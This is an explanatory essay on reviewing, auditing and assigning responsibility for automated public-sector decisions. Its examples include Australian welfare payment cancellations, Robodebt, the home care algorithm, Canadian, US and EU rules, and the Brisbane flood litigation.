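Idaho can raise K.C.'s budget without immediately cutting anyone else's. But if Joan wins her appeal after the authority has filled all 40 places, someone must lose a place, Joan must wait, or the authority must pay for a 41st.

Taking the place back from the person ranked 40th follows the correct order, but he has done nothing wrong and may already have made plans that depend on having the place. The authority could avoid this by making some offers provisional. Suppose it expects nine of the 90 refused applicants to ask for a review and three of them to succeed. It would confirm the first 37 places at once, tell the next three people that their places depend on the reviews, and decide the reviews within 14 days. If each place lasts a quarter, keeping three empty for two weeks leaves about 1% of the programme's capacity unused. If more than three reviews succeed,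 the other successful applicants should get the first places in the next quarter.

This would not work for a donor liver. A surgeon cannot take it back from Alan if Ruth later shows that the computer used an old blood test, so her hospital has to check her record before the liver is offered to anyone. Most queues would benefit from a similar early check. If the authority had sent Joan her entries a week before running the list, she could have corrected "lives with spouse" with a phone call.

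A successful appeal may also reveal other people with the same problem. Suppose nine applicants in Joan's quarter had an out-of-date household entry, and three of them, including Joan, would have earned a place if their entries had been correct. If the authority corrects only Joan's entry, she replaces the person ranked 40th while two others remain wrongly refused. It should correct all nine entries and rerun the ranking, which would displace the people ranked 38th to 40th. It has already told those three that their places are provisional.

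On 3 June 2026, the Australian government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their needs were. The opposition's override bill included a right for anyone assessed since November 2025 to request a reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. That right would help some people, but not those who do not suspect a mistake. If an agency can find those people in its own database, it should write to them without waiting for a request.

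The agency can easily search its records for a wrong field. If the reviewer finds instead that an assessor misjudged how well someone walks, the agency should have another assessor recheck a sample of the first assessor's cases.

### A procedure for reviews

An agency could adopt the following procedure before it sends its first refusal. The suggested time limits are for a programme like Joan's, but a liver scheme or a drought order would need shorter ones.

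| Stage | What the agency does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before ranking | Sends applicants their own entries to check | 7 days to reply |
| Refusal | Gives the score, the cut-off, the points for each fact and the reviewer's name | Same day as the list |
| Request | Accepts a phone call and finds a helper for anyone who needs one | 7 days after the letter arrives |
| Internal review | Has someone outside the original decision check the facts, the rank and whether the rule fits the person | 14 days, or 2 if delay is dangerous |
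| Existing services | Continues them at the old level unless the person opts out | Until the review decision |
| Similar cases | Searches for the same error and corrects every affected result | 30 days |
| Outside review | Gives the tribunal the full list, with names removed | 7 days after the tribunal asks |

The reviewer must have the power to replace the original decision with a new one. If the statute makes the algorithm's output binding, the agency needs parliament to grant that power, and should not advertise the process as a full review until parliament does. The reviewer also needs a written standard for using the power, or the most persuasive applicants will do best.

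Continuing services during an appeal costs money and favours people who already have them over new applicants such as Joan. A strict time limit keeps that cost down and puts it on the party that controls the delay. The notice must also state whether a person who loses has to repay anything, because someone on a low income may otherwise opt out for fear of a bill.

The workload in Joan's programme would be modest. Mr Haddad's departure record took three hours and 40 minutes, and nine reviews of that length would take 33 hours a quarter.

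## Auditing the model and the decisions made with it

Joan's authority would learn something from nine reviews a quarter about the applicants who complain, but very little about the other 121. An audit also covers cases that nobody has questioned.

An auditor could carry out four kinds of audit at the authority. A legal audit compares the software with the statute, and the authority would narrowly pass because the manager's screen lets him change the order. A reproduction audit checks whether an outsider using the published rules gets the same output. Joan's score would pass, since 24 + 18 + 0 + 9 is 51. An outcome audit checks whether the results are right for the people concerned, and would reveal that Joan's husband is dead. A conduct audit checks whether the manager examined any cases before he pressed the button, and he did not. The authority could therefore publish a truthful and entirely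 favourable report by commissioning only the legal and reproduction audits.

### When "must" became "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of fixed rules that determine when unemployed people lose their income support. It sorts people into zones but does not rank them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a payment ends.

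1. A job seeker who misses a compulsory task, such as an appointment, without a valid reason gets a demerit.
2. After three demerits an employment services provider checks whether the tasks suit the person. After five, Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, checks again. If the tasks are suitable, the person enters the penalty zone.
3. In that zone, one further failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, and another costs two weeks'.
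4. After a third failure, a Services Australia official decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse and records the answer.
5. If the official records that there was no excuse, the software cancels the payment. The person must wait four weeks and reapply.

Until April 2022, the law said that an official who found no excuse "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The software went on cancelling payments as before, and officials did not consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had developed the amendment, told the Ombudsman that the new wording was meant to reflect existing practice, so nobody had planned any changes.

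DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) reports a total of 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some copies of the Ombudsman's report appear to give 9,642 people because a footnote number runs into the figure. According to iTnews, outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

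DEWR already had a regular assurance programme, and it told senators that the programme checked the software against policy and legislation. The programme did find other faults. Two defects dating from July 2018 had kept people in the penalty zone too long, and the repair in August 2023 created another. These three defects and a fourth that staff found in May 2024 affected 1,326 people. The department repaid about 1,280 of them a total of $1,233,527, or roughly $960 each.

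The programme probably caught these defects because the software was breaking the department's own rules. In the unlawful cancellations, the software matched the department's procedures, but both were out of date. A legal audit therefore has to start from the current text of the Act rather than the agency's manual.

The auditor should try to use every power that the statute grants with the word "may." For example, in a test copy of the system, she could record that an invented job seeker had no excuse and then try to continue the payment. DEWR's software would have cancelled the payment before she could. A lawyer and someone who knows the software need to run this test together. According to iTnews, people had wrongly assumed that the part of DEWR that drafted the law also knew how the automated system worked.

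The agency should repeat the test before any amendment takes effect. Testing only at launch would not have helped here, because the software matched the law for about its first four years.

A legal audit cannot show what the right result would have been. Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, and others would have kept them. To find out how many, officials would have to decide each case again. Software can also pass a legal audit by correctly applying a poor law. If the health department has read the home care rules correctly, Nora's funding level is lawful, even if it is much too low for someone with dementia.

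### Reproducing an output

In a reproduction audit, an outsider writes a program from the published rules, runs invented cases through it and compares the results with the agency's. With a fixed rule, every output should match, so even one unexplained difference is a finding.

The invented cases should include people on either side of each threshold, and pairs who differ in only one answer. Some should also follow a person over time. A tester could have taken an invented job seeker through the penalty zone day by day, adding an extra penalty, to see whether the software released him on the right date. DEWR saw signs of the 2018 defects in 2020 but misunderstood them, and did not identify their impact until July 2023.

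The agency should rerun the whole set of tests after every release, because repairs can introduce faults, as DEWR's did. An untested change also altered the British liver scheme for eight days.

Machine learning makes outputs harder to reproduce, because there may be no rules for an outsider to follow. In that case, the auditor needs a saved copy of the model and a record of which version produced each output. Flint's pipe model changed as crews reported what they had dug up, so a correct list from March could differ from one the same software produced in April.

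Australia's health department could publish the answers and funding levels of 50 invented home care applicants and invite universities to reproduce the levels from the answers. This would help settle whether outsiders can do so.

Publishing the rules can let people game them, for example when an assessor can choose between "independent" and "needs supervision" and knows which one brings more money. An agency that fears this for an advisory score could instead give the full formula to an auditor in confidence. This is a much weaker reason to keep a binding rule secret, because people should be able to read the law that decides what they receive.

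A successful reproduction shows that the software follows the rules. The reproduction would give Joan the same 51 points no matter how long ago her husband had died.

### The Robodebt recommendations

Australia has had official advice since July 2023 to let outsiders examine its formulas. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations after an automated scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 concern automated decisions in general.

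Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. People affected by a decision should have a clear way to get it reviewed, and agencies should explain in plain language how the process works. Agencies should also make business rules and algorithms available for "independent expert scrutiny", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Recommendation 17.2 is for a new or expanded body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering their technical side and their effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

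The government accepted both. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* promised money to develop the legal framework and to strengthen the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The government said it might set up a dedicated body to do the auditing or give the power to an existing one, according to Information Age's *Govt commits to automation overhaul after robodebt*.

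Progress since then has been slow. BTW Media reports that the government's update of March 2026 still listed important work on the framework and on auditing as ongoing. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, from July, says the Attorney-General now has the job of leading the framework's development. It also reports that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming it, and none published a policy on how they used the technology.

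Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to implement the two recommendations. It would require transparency, human override for high-risk decisions and a right to quick review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, lists no stage after the second reading that day in its entry *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, the government has proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations" in the national disability scheme, including decisions that involve discretion.

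Waiting for government-wide rules has already delayed protections for job seekers. The 2022 law that gave officials their discretion over job seekers' payments also required DEWR's Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering issues such as bias, privacy and natural justice. DEWR drafted one but postponed it to match the government-wide rules. More than three years after parliament imposed the duty, neither the framework nor the rules were in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made its framework and revised it later, which would have given job seekers at least some protection in the meantime.

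### A blind second assessment

Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that Senator David Pocock criticised the health department for launching the home care algorithm without comparing its results with clinicians' independent judgement.

The department's secretary, Blair Comley, replied that policy evaluation was moving from testing only the finished product to checking each step along the way. Checking each step is useful, but a final test is still needed because small changes can add up. Comley said it was hard to say whether the final algorithm was, for instance, 97% the same as the tested one. If a 97% match meant that 3% of people got a different result, that would be about 7,500 of the 250,000 older Australians assessed in the first half of 2026.

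Pocock also described a man with severely impaired sight who could find his own toilet because he knew the house, but could not see which medicines he was taking. The algorithm gave him level two, and the senator thought any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. Joan's manager corrected this kind of mistake for Mr Haddad. One story cannot show how often it happens, so the auditor needs a random sample.

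The necessary sample size depends on what the auditor wants to know. If 10% of results are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 29 contains no wrong results is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

| What the auditor wants | Calculation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one error if 10% of results are wrong | 1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95.3% | 29 |
| The same chance if 2% are wrong | 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 95.1% | 149 |
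| An estimate of a 10% error rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence | 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03² = 384.2 | 385 |

Checking a sample of 29 funding levels takes little effort, but finding no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If 2% of funding levels were wrong, all 29 would still be right more than half the time. At the volume of early 2026, a 2% error rate would mean 5,000 wrong levels in six months.

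At three hours a case, 385 second assessments would take 1,155 hours, or about 30 weeks of one clinician's time. Paying for that time would be a small expense for a system whose contracts with assessment organisations are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the ANAO.

An audit of the home care algorithm could run as follows.

1. The auditor draws cases at random from everyone the agency assessed, including people whom it refused.
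2. A clinician who has seen neither the first assessor's answers nor the algorithm's result interviews the person. She fills in the same questionnaire.
3. She then writes down the level she thinks is right, using the official description of each level.
4. The auditor runs her answers through the algorithm.
5. For one case in five, another clinician repeats the assessment.

The fourth step helps separate two causes of error. Suppose the algorithm gave Nora level two and the clinician chose level five. If the formula also produces level five from the clinician's answers, the first assessor probably recorded something wrongly. If it still produces level two, the formula probably undervalues what the clinician saw. The auditor should interview people soon after their first assessment, because a person with dementia may get worse between the two.

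The repeat assessments matter because clinicians also disagree with each other, and the Hindustan Times makes the same point about the experts whose ratings went into the tool. If two clinicians choose different levels in 12% of cases, an algorithm that differs from one of them in 15% may be no worse than a colleague. Clinicians may also choose generous funding levels when they do not have to find the money. A better standard than their choices would be how people fare afterwards, such as whether those on each level stay safe at home. Measuring this takes years, and falls and hospital admissions have many causes besides the funding level.

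A sample large enough for the whole country may be too small for a region. If 5% of applicants live in remote areas, a random sample of 385 would include about 19 of them. An estimated error rate of 10% for that group would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. To report on remote applicants with the original precision, the auditor needs another 385 cases from remote areas. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with error rates of 10% and 15%, she needs nearly 700 cases from each.

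Audits of small programmes need fewer cases. For the 130 applicants in Joan's quarter, an auditor would need to read 98 files to estimate a 10% error rate to within three percentage points. But many of those errors would not change who gets a place, so the auditor should also read the files just above and below the cut-off.

An auditor can check a model's prediction when officials can later observe the outcome, such as whether a service line in Flint is lead. Flint's random inspections made this possible even where the model predicted no lead. An agency should keep some random inspections even when they look wasteful.

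### Checking what officials did

A conduct audit examines decisions that officials have already signed, whereas the tests with planted errors and hidden scores measure how officials behave when someone is studying them. The auditor picks a sample and looks for evidence that somebody examined each case before accepting the output: which files the official opened, how long those files stayed open, and any fact in the written reasons that was not on the screen.

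In the job seekers' case, an auditor might have found the error by examining a single decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that once officials had rejected a person's excuse, they did not consider whether to cancel. An auditor who asked why cancellation was appropriate in any of the 985 decisions would probably have found no reason, and could then have checked whether the statute required one. DEWR and Services Australia did carry out quality checks, but these failed to identify the error.

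The evidence an auditor should look for depends on whether the model's output is legally advisory or binding. If it is advisory, as at Joan's authority, the auditor should expect some sign that the official formed a view. If it is binding, the auditor should look only at how the official checked the facts, and should not criticise a delegate for accepting a level he had no power to change.

A conduct audit is weak evidence of whether the decisions were good, since a manager may approve 40 names unread and all 40 may be the right people. Officials can also learn to leave files open without reading them, so the auditor should ask a few of them what they remember about cases in the sample.

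### Duties in Canada, the United States and the European Union

Three governments have written rules that require some of this checking, but none requires all four audits. The rules differ most in whether they cover simple tools.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, including systems built from fixed rules. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels. The department must test its data for bias, monitor outcomes and consult its lawyers from the concept stage. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for these duties unless the department names someone else. The directive does not bind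 the provinces, which run most of Canada's health care.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, applies to federal agencies whose AI is the principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained human oversight and a way to appeal. An independent reviewer within the agency must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum would not have covered Idaho's budget tool or Flint's pipe model, because a state and a city ran them.

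The EU's AI Act (2024) sets the most detailed duties, but many of the tools agencies use to rank people may fall outside it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Joan's points table is therefore outside the Act. Statistical scores are harder to classify because their weights come from data, but the European Commission's guidelines also exclude some simple prediction methods.

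The Act lists high-risk uses for systems that count as AI. In health, these include deciding who is eligible for essential public services such as healthcare, reducing or withdrawing those services, and sorting patients in an emergency. In water, the list covers safety components in the supply system, such as software that monitors pressure to prevent accidents. A model that ranks lead pipes for replacement, or selects which farms must stop pumping, is probably not a safety component and may not be high-risk.

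Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and disregard or override its output, and the agency must give them the training and authority to do so. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. A person harmed by a decision may ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act exempts water-supply systems from the impact assessment and the right to explanation, but not from human oversight.

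A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these listed uses until 2 December 2027. Until then, people in the EU can still use the separate right in data-protection law that the Austrian phone customer relied on.

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal departments | Federal agencies | Public bodies and companies that supply or use high-risk systems |
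| Does it cover fixed rules? | Yes | Generally not | No |
| Who answers for the assessment | The assistant deputy minister for the programme | The person who signs to accept the risk | The organisation using the system |
| Timing | In force | In force; minimum practices due by April 2026 | High-risk duties from December 2027 |

Canada's wider coverage suits these programmes better. The software that unlawfully cancelled 985 payments applied fixed rules, and the royal commission described Robodebt as a system of business rules too. An agency in Europe could avoid the Act's duty to allow an override by choosing a rigid formula, which may be where people need an override most.

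### Who orders the audit and who must answer it

The team that built or runs a model should not choose its auditor. A national auditor is better placed to audit the model, but it has many other programmes to examine. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, lists the aged care assessment system only as something it "could assess". The agency therefore has to pay for routine audits and let someone outside the programme choose the auditor and the cases.

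Agencies need to commit in advance to publishing audits, because they can lawfully withhold bad news. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises a national audit that found 18 freedom-of-information requests for the agency's privacy assessments since 2020. One succeeded, and 14 failed because the agency claimed legal privilege. A legal audit is especially easy to withhold this way because lawyers write it. The agency can keep the lawyers' advice private and still publish each power they tested, whether the software allowed officials to use it, and how many people any fault affected.

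*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes periodic audits while a system is in use and an independent regulator that answers to parliament. It also recommends that approvals for high-risk systems expire after a set period. If renewal requires a satisfactory audit, agencies have a reason to get one done on time.

Every audit should go to a named official who has the power to stop the model. For Joan's authority that is the medical director, and for Australian home care it is the secretary of the health department. For the job seekers' system it was the secretary of DEWR, who told senators that she was responsible for its administration and had a duty to change an unlawful process, or to pause the decisions if she could not. A forum needs this kind of answer, but hers came 17 months after outside lawyers had found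 the problem.

The official should have 30 days to reply in public to each finding. She should state what she will fix and by when, whether the model will stay in use until then, and how she will find the people it has already harmed. The reply should go to a body that can question her, such as a parliamentary committee or the authority's board. Accepting findings is easier than acting on them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that DEWR and Services Australia accepted all seven of its recommendations. The government had also accepted the royal commission's recommendations. A finding should stay open until the auditor has repeated the failed test and the system has passed.

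| Audit | Who should carry it out | When | What should trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Lawyers and testers from outside the programme | At launch and before any change in the law takes effect | The software blocks a power that the statute gives |
| Reproduction | A university or other outside expert | After every release | An unexplained difference that could change someone's result |
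| Outcome | Clinicians or engineers whom the national auditor or ombudsman appoints | Every year | An error rate above a limit set beforehand, overall or in any group |
| Conduct | Internal auditors who do not report to the programme's managers | Every quarter | Signed decisions with no sign that anyone examined the case |

Pausing a model that imposes penalties is simple, because people keep their payments. Pausing a ranking is harder, because the 40 places or the next donor liver must still go to somebody. The agency should keep the last version that passed its audits ready to run, along with a written method for deciding by hand if no version is safe.

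## Assigning responsibility after a recommendation causes harm

Suppose no audit finds the out-of-date entry in Joan's record in time. Three weeks after the authority refuses her a place, she falls in her kitchen and breaks her hip, and her daughter asks who is responsible.

The authority could discipline the nurse who left "lives with spouse" in the record, or the manager who approved the list. It could blame the contractor who chose to fill in the field from old hospital records. The daughter might blame the medical director, who adopted the ranking. Or they might all blame "the system", in which case nobody would be held accountable.

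### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame whoever was closest to the event. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains that the operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

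The nurse is in roughly this position. The software had already filled in the field, which gave her a reason to skip it. She could have corrected the entry, so she bears some responsibility. But if the authority disciplines her and closes the case, the software will go on copying old entries into other patients' records. The manager had the power to change the list, and failing to use that power does not make him a crumple zone.

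Most legal experts still hold doctors responsible for decisions they make with the help of AI, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Some commentators think doctors may also become liable for ignoring a tool once its use is standard practice.

Suppliers can be harder to hold liable. In American drug law, the learned intermediary doctrine generally lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) argues that the doctrine works differently when AI advises the doctor and when it advises the patient directly. It adds that malpractice law may come to require doctors to check whether patients have had prescribing advice from AI.

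Joan's contractor could similarly argue that he told the authority where the entries came from and it chose to use them. The authority should settle that point in the contract by stating who tests the pre-filled data, who pays to correct it and which records the supplier must hand over after an accident.

When the law leaves an official no choice, as with Nora's funding level, the blame should fall on those above the official. If Nora scalds herself because the level was too low, the minister and the health department should be held responsible.

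### When nobody could have predicted the error

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms caused by machines that keep learning. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict how such a machine will behave. Matthias thought society must either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

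The argument does not apply to Joan's points table or Idaho's budget tool, because anyone with the weights could have calculated each result in advance. Even with machine learning, an agency can predict more than the argument suggests. No one could say which homes Flint's pipe model would misclassify, but its designers knew from testing that it got about one home in twelve wrong. An official who adopts a model with that error rate can be held responsible for accepting the rate and for how the city handles the misclassified homes.

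The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. But an agency decides how much control its staff have. If it lets a model's output take effect and gives nobody the power to stop it or the duty to explain its mistakes, the agency has created the gap in responsibility itself, and it can close that gap by assigning someone that power and that duty.

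Naming an accountable official gives a tribunal someone to question, but it does not make her morally guilty of an error she took every reasonable step to prevent. Matthias may be right that sometimes nobody deserves blame. Even then, the agency can owe the injured person an explanation and compensation, much as employers often pay for workplace accidents that were nobody's fault.

### How people judge doctors who reject AI advice

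In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. In March 2020, American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). Her doctor followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating suggests less liability.

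In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and doctors from four German academic hospitals because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
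|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, repeat | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

All four groups rated a doctor who accepted standard advice higher than one who rejected it. Rejecting unusual advice did not clearly protect the doctor, even though it meant giving the standard dose.

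The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points among Americans in 2020 to 0.71 in the repeat. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the repeat also used different question wording and had participants imagine a lawsuit. In 2020 the researchers excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the pattern.

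The design also makes rejection look worse than it would in ordinary practice. Every patient was harmed, so, as Tobia and colleagues point out, every doctor who rejected the advice had rejected correct advice. Doctors who correctly reject bad advice seldom end up in court. The results therefore cover only mistaken rejections and cannot show whether rejecting advice is risky overall.

An AI's correct answer also counted against the radiologist in a study led by Michael Bernstein. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, one of them about a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed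 it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly clears a scan reduced support for the patient from a half to a third.

In a follow-up, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overlooked a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading the scan beforehand also meant reading it twice, so the difference could reflect either forming her own view first or the extra effort. Still, the result gives officials a reason to record their view before they see a rank. The penalty for wrongly contradicting a machine also makes it more tempting to follow its advice to avoid blame.

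None of these participants judged a public official, who may face a complaint from whichever applicant loses the place. They also read short stories and did not hear witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors. The experiments are a reasonable guide to which way blame shifts, but an agency should not expect the same percentages.

### What the Brisbane flood manual required

In January 2011, during days of heavy rain, four engineers had to decide how much water to release from Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane. They followed a flood manual they had drafted. The manual was a written procedure, not a ranking model, and it set out release strategies based on how high the engineers expected the lake to rise. They used computer models to help predict this.

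The manual ranked the dam's safety first, preventing urban flooding second, and keeping rural bridges open last. The normal full level was 67 metres. Above 75.7 metres, emergency embankments would start to wash away and release a large, uncontrolled flow. Releasing water early could submerge bridges, but waiting could leave too little room for the next storm.

On 11 January the engineers had to release a lot of water to protect the dam when the rivers below it were already high. Thousands of homes and businesses flooded. In 2014 Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a sports shop in Brisbane, sued in New South Wales on behalf of about 6,870 people and organisations. The courts there applied Queensland law.

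The Supreme Court of New South Wales ruled for a flooded Brisbane shop in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The trial judge found that the engineers operating Wivenhoe Dam had based releases on rain that had already fallen, when the manual required them to use forecasts, and had given too much weight to keeping bridges open. The court's *Judgment Summary* (2019) calls these "systemic failures" to apply the manual, not reasonable mistakes made under pressure. Releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39% and 51% of the Brisbane River's peak flow just upstream of the city. The judge accepted a simulation in which earlier releases would have kept the shop dry.

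The engineers worked for three employers, and the court held the employers liable for the engineers' negligence. It assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dam; 30% to SunWater, which provided flood management services; and 20% to the State of Queensland.

### Why the finding against Seqwater fell

SunWater and the State settled, and a judge approved the settlement on 4 May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the flood victims' law firm. That left Seqwater alone in the appeal, which it won on 8 September.

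The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) found that the trial judge had applied the wrong standard. In ordinary negligence, a defendant is liable for failing to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, but section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. An authority can therefore avoid liability even if the court considers its conduct unreasonable.

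The appeal judges also read the manual differently from the trial judge, who had thought that engineers must choose a strategy by predicting the lake's level as if they would release no water. In an invented example, the lake stands at 68 metres, forecast rain would raise it by 3 metres, and planned releases would lower it by 1.5. The predicted level is 71 metres if the engineers ignore the releases and 69.5 if they count them. If a strategy allowing larger releases began at 70 metres, the engineers would have to adopt it only if they ignored the planned releases.

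The appeal court held that the manual did not require engineers to ignore releases. It therefore overturned the findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January, which had assumed that the manual did. The judges also thought it was reasonable for the engineers to close the flood centre on 2 January, when the lake was ten centimetres above its full level and forecasters did not predict significant rain.

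The appeal court did not accept everything the engineers had done. It agreed with the trial judge that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts. But the four engineers had worked by consensus and ultimately followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater. The court was not persuaded that Seqwater's two engineers had breached the section 36 standard by failing to depart from that strategy.

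### Following or departing from a procedure

The ruling reduces the legal risk to Queensland officials both when they follow a procedure and when they depart from it. A court should not find officials negligent for following one reasonable reading of the text merely because it prefers another. The appeal judges also said that departing from the manual would not by itself breach the section 36 standard. An official who sees that a procedure does not fit the case therefore has less reason to follow it out of fear of a lawsuit.

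Following the procedure is still safer in one respect, because a separate Queensland law can protect people who follow an approved flood manual. They lose that protection if a court finds that they did not follow it.

The ruling covers claims for damages under one state's law, so an employer, inquiry or ombudsman can still criticise an official. *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the Queensland government's lawyers at Crown Law, explains that public authorities now have more scope to defend negligence claims. An authority may therefore owe people with flooded homes nothing, even for conduct that a court considers careless. Neilson (2021), in *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal*, put the total compensation at almost $900 million before the appeal. The appeal court dismissed the claims against Seqwater, which had been liable for half.

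The engineers also benefited from ambiguity in a manual they had written. An agency should ask someone outside the team to approve such a manual and add worked examples. One example showing whether to count planned releases could have settled much of this dispute before the flood.

The case is also an argument for recording the reasons for a decision on the day it is made. The trial opened nearly seven years after the flood, and three of the engineers testified. They accepted, at least in part, that they could not remember their reasoning beyond what their reports and saved computer runs showed. The judge rejected much of their testimony as self-justifying reconstruction.

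### Four names for Joan's fall

Before it ran the first list, Joan's authority could have named four people and given each of them the power to prevent the failures they would answer for.

| Part of the work | Who answers | What the investigation finds | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and weights | Dr Helen Marsh, medical director | The weights did not harm Joan. With a correct record, she would have scored 66 and had a place. | She explains the 15 points for living alone to the board if Joan's daughter asks. |
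| Validation | Owen Clarke, head of information | He approved the pre-filled field without checking how many entries were out of date. | He stops the pre-filling, finds every affected applicant and pursues the contractor. |
| Individual decision | Martin Bell, programme manager | He approved 40 names without reading a file. | He explains this to Dr Marsh, who changes the screen and gives him time to read files. |
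| Review | Priya Nair, reviewer | The letter left out the score and the way to appeal, so Joan never asked for a review. | She offers Joan the next free place if it can still help her, and rewrites the letter. |

Clarke and Nair bear the most responsibility. Bell was also at fault, but even if he had read the ten files closest to the cut-off, he would not have seen Joan's, which ranked 52nd. The authority may discipline him for approving names without reading the files, but it would be wrong to record that he caused her injury.

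The contractor is not in the table because Joan never dealt with him. Clarke accepted his design, so Clarke is accountable for it. The authority can then make its own claim under the contract.

A court might still find nobody liable. Suppose 20 in every 100 people like Joan fall within three months without the programme, and 12 in every 100 fall with it. The programme would have prevented eight of the 20 falls, so there is about a 40% chance that the refusal caused Joan's. A court that asks whether the refusal more likely than not caused the injury would reject her claim. If the authority wrongly refused 100 such people, about eight would fall because of it and none of them could prove it. The authority should therefore investigate every wrong refusal, even if the person cannot prove it injured them.

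### Whether four names leave no one responsible

The table names four people, so each can blame another, which naming only one person would prevent. Clarke can say that Bell should have read the files, Bell can say that Clarke should have tested the data, and both can say that Nair should have caught the mistake.

The Brisbane case gives the objection some support. The appeal court counted in Seqwater's favour the fact that its engineers had followed the senior engineer's strategy. But that engineer worked for SunWater, which had already settled, so the judges did not have to decide whether SunWater was liable.

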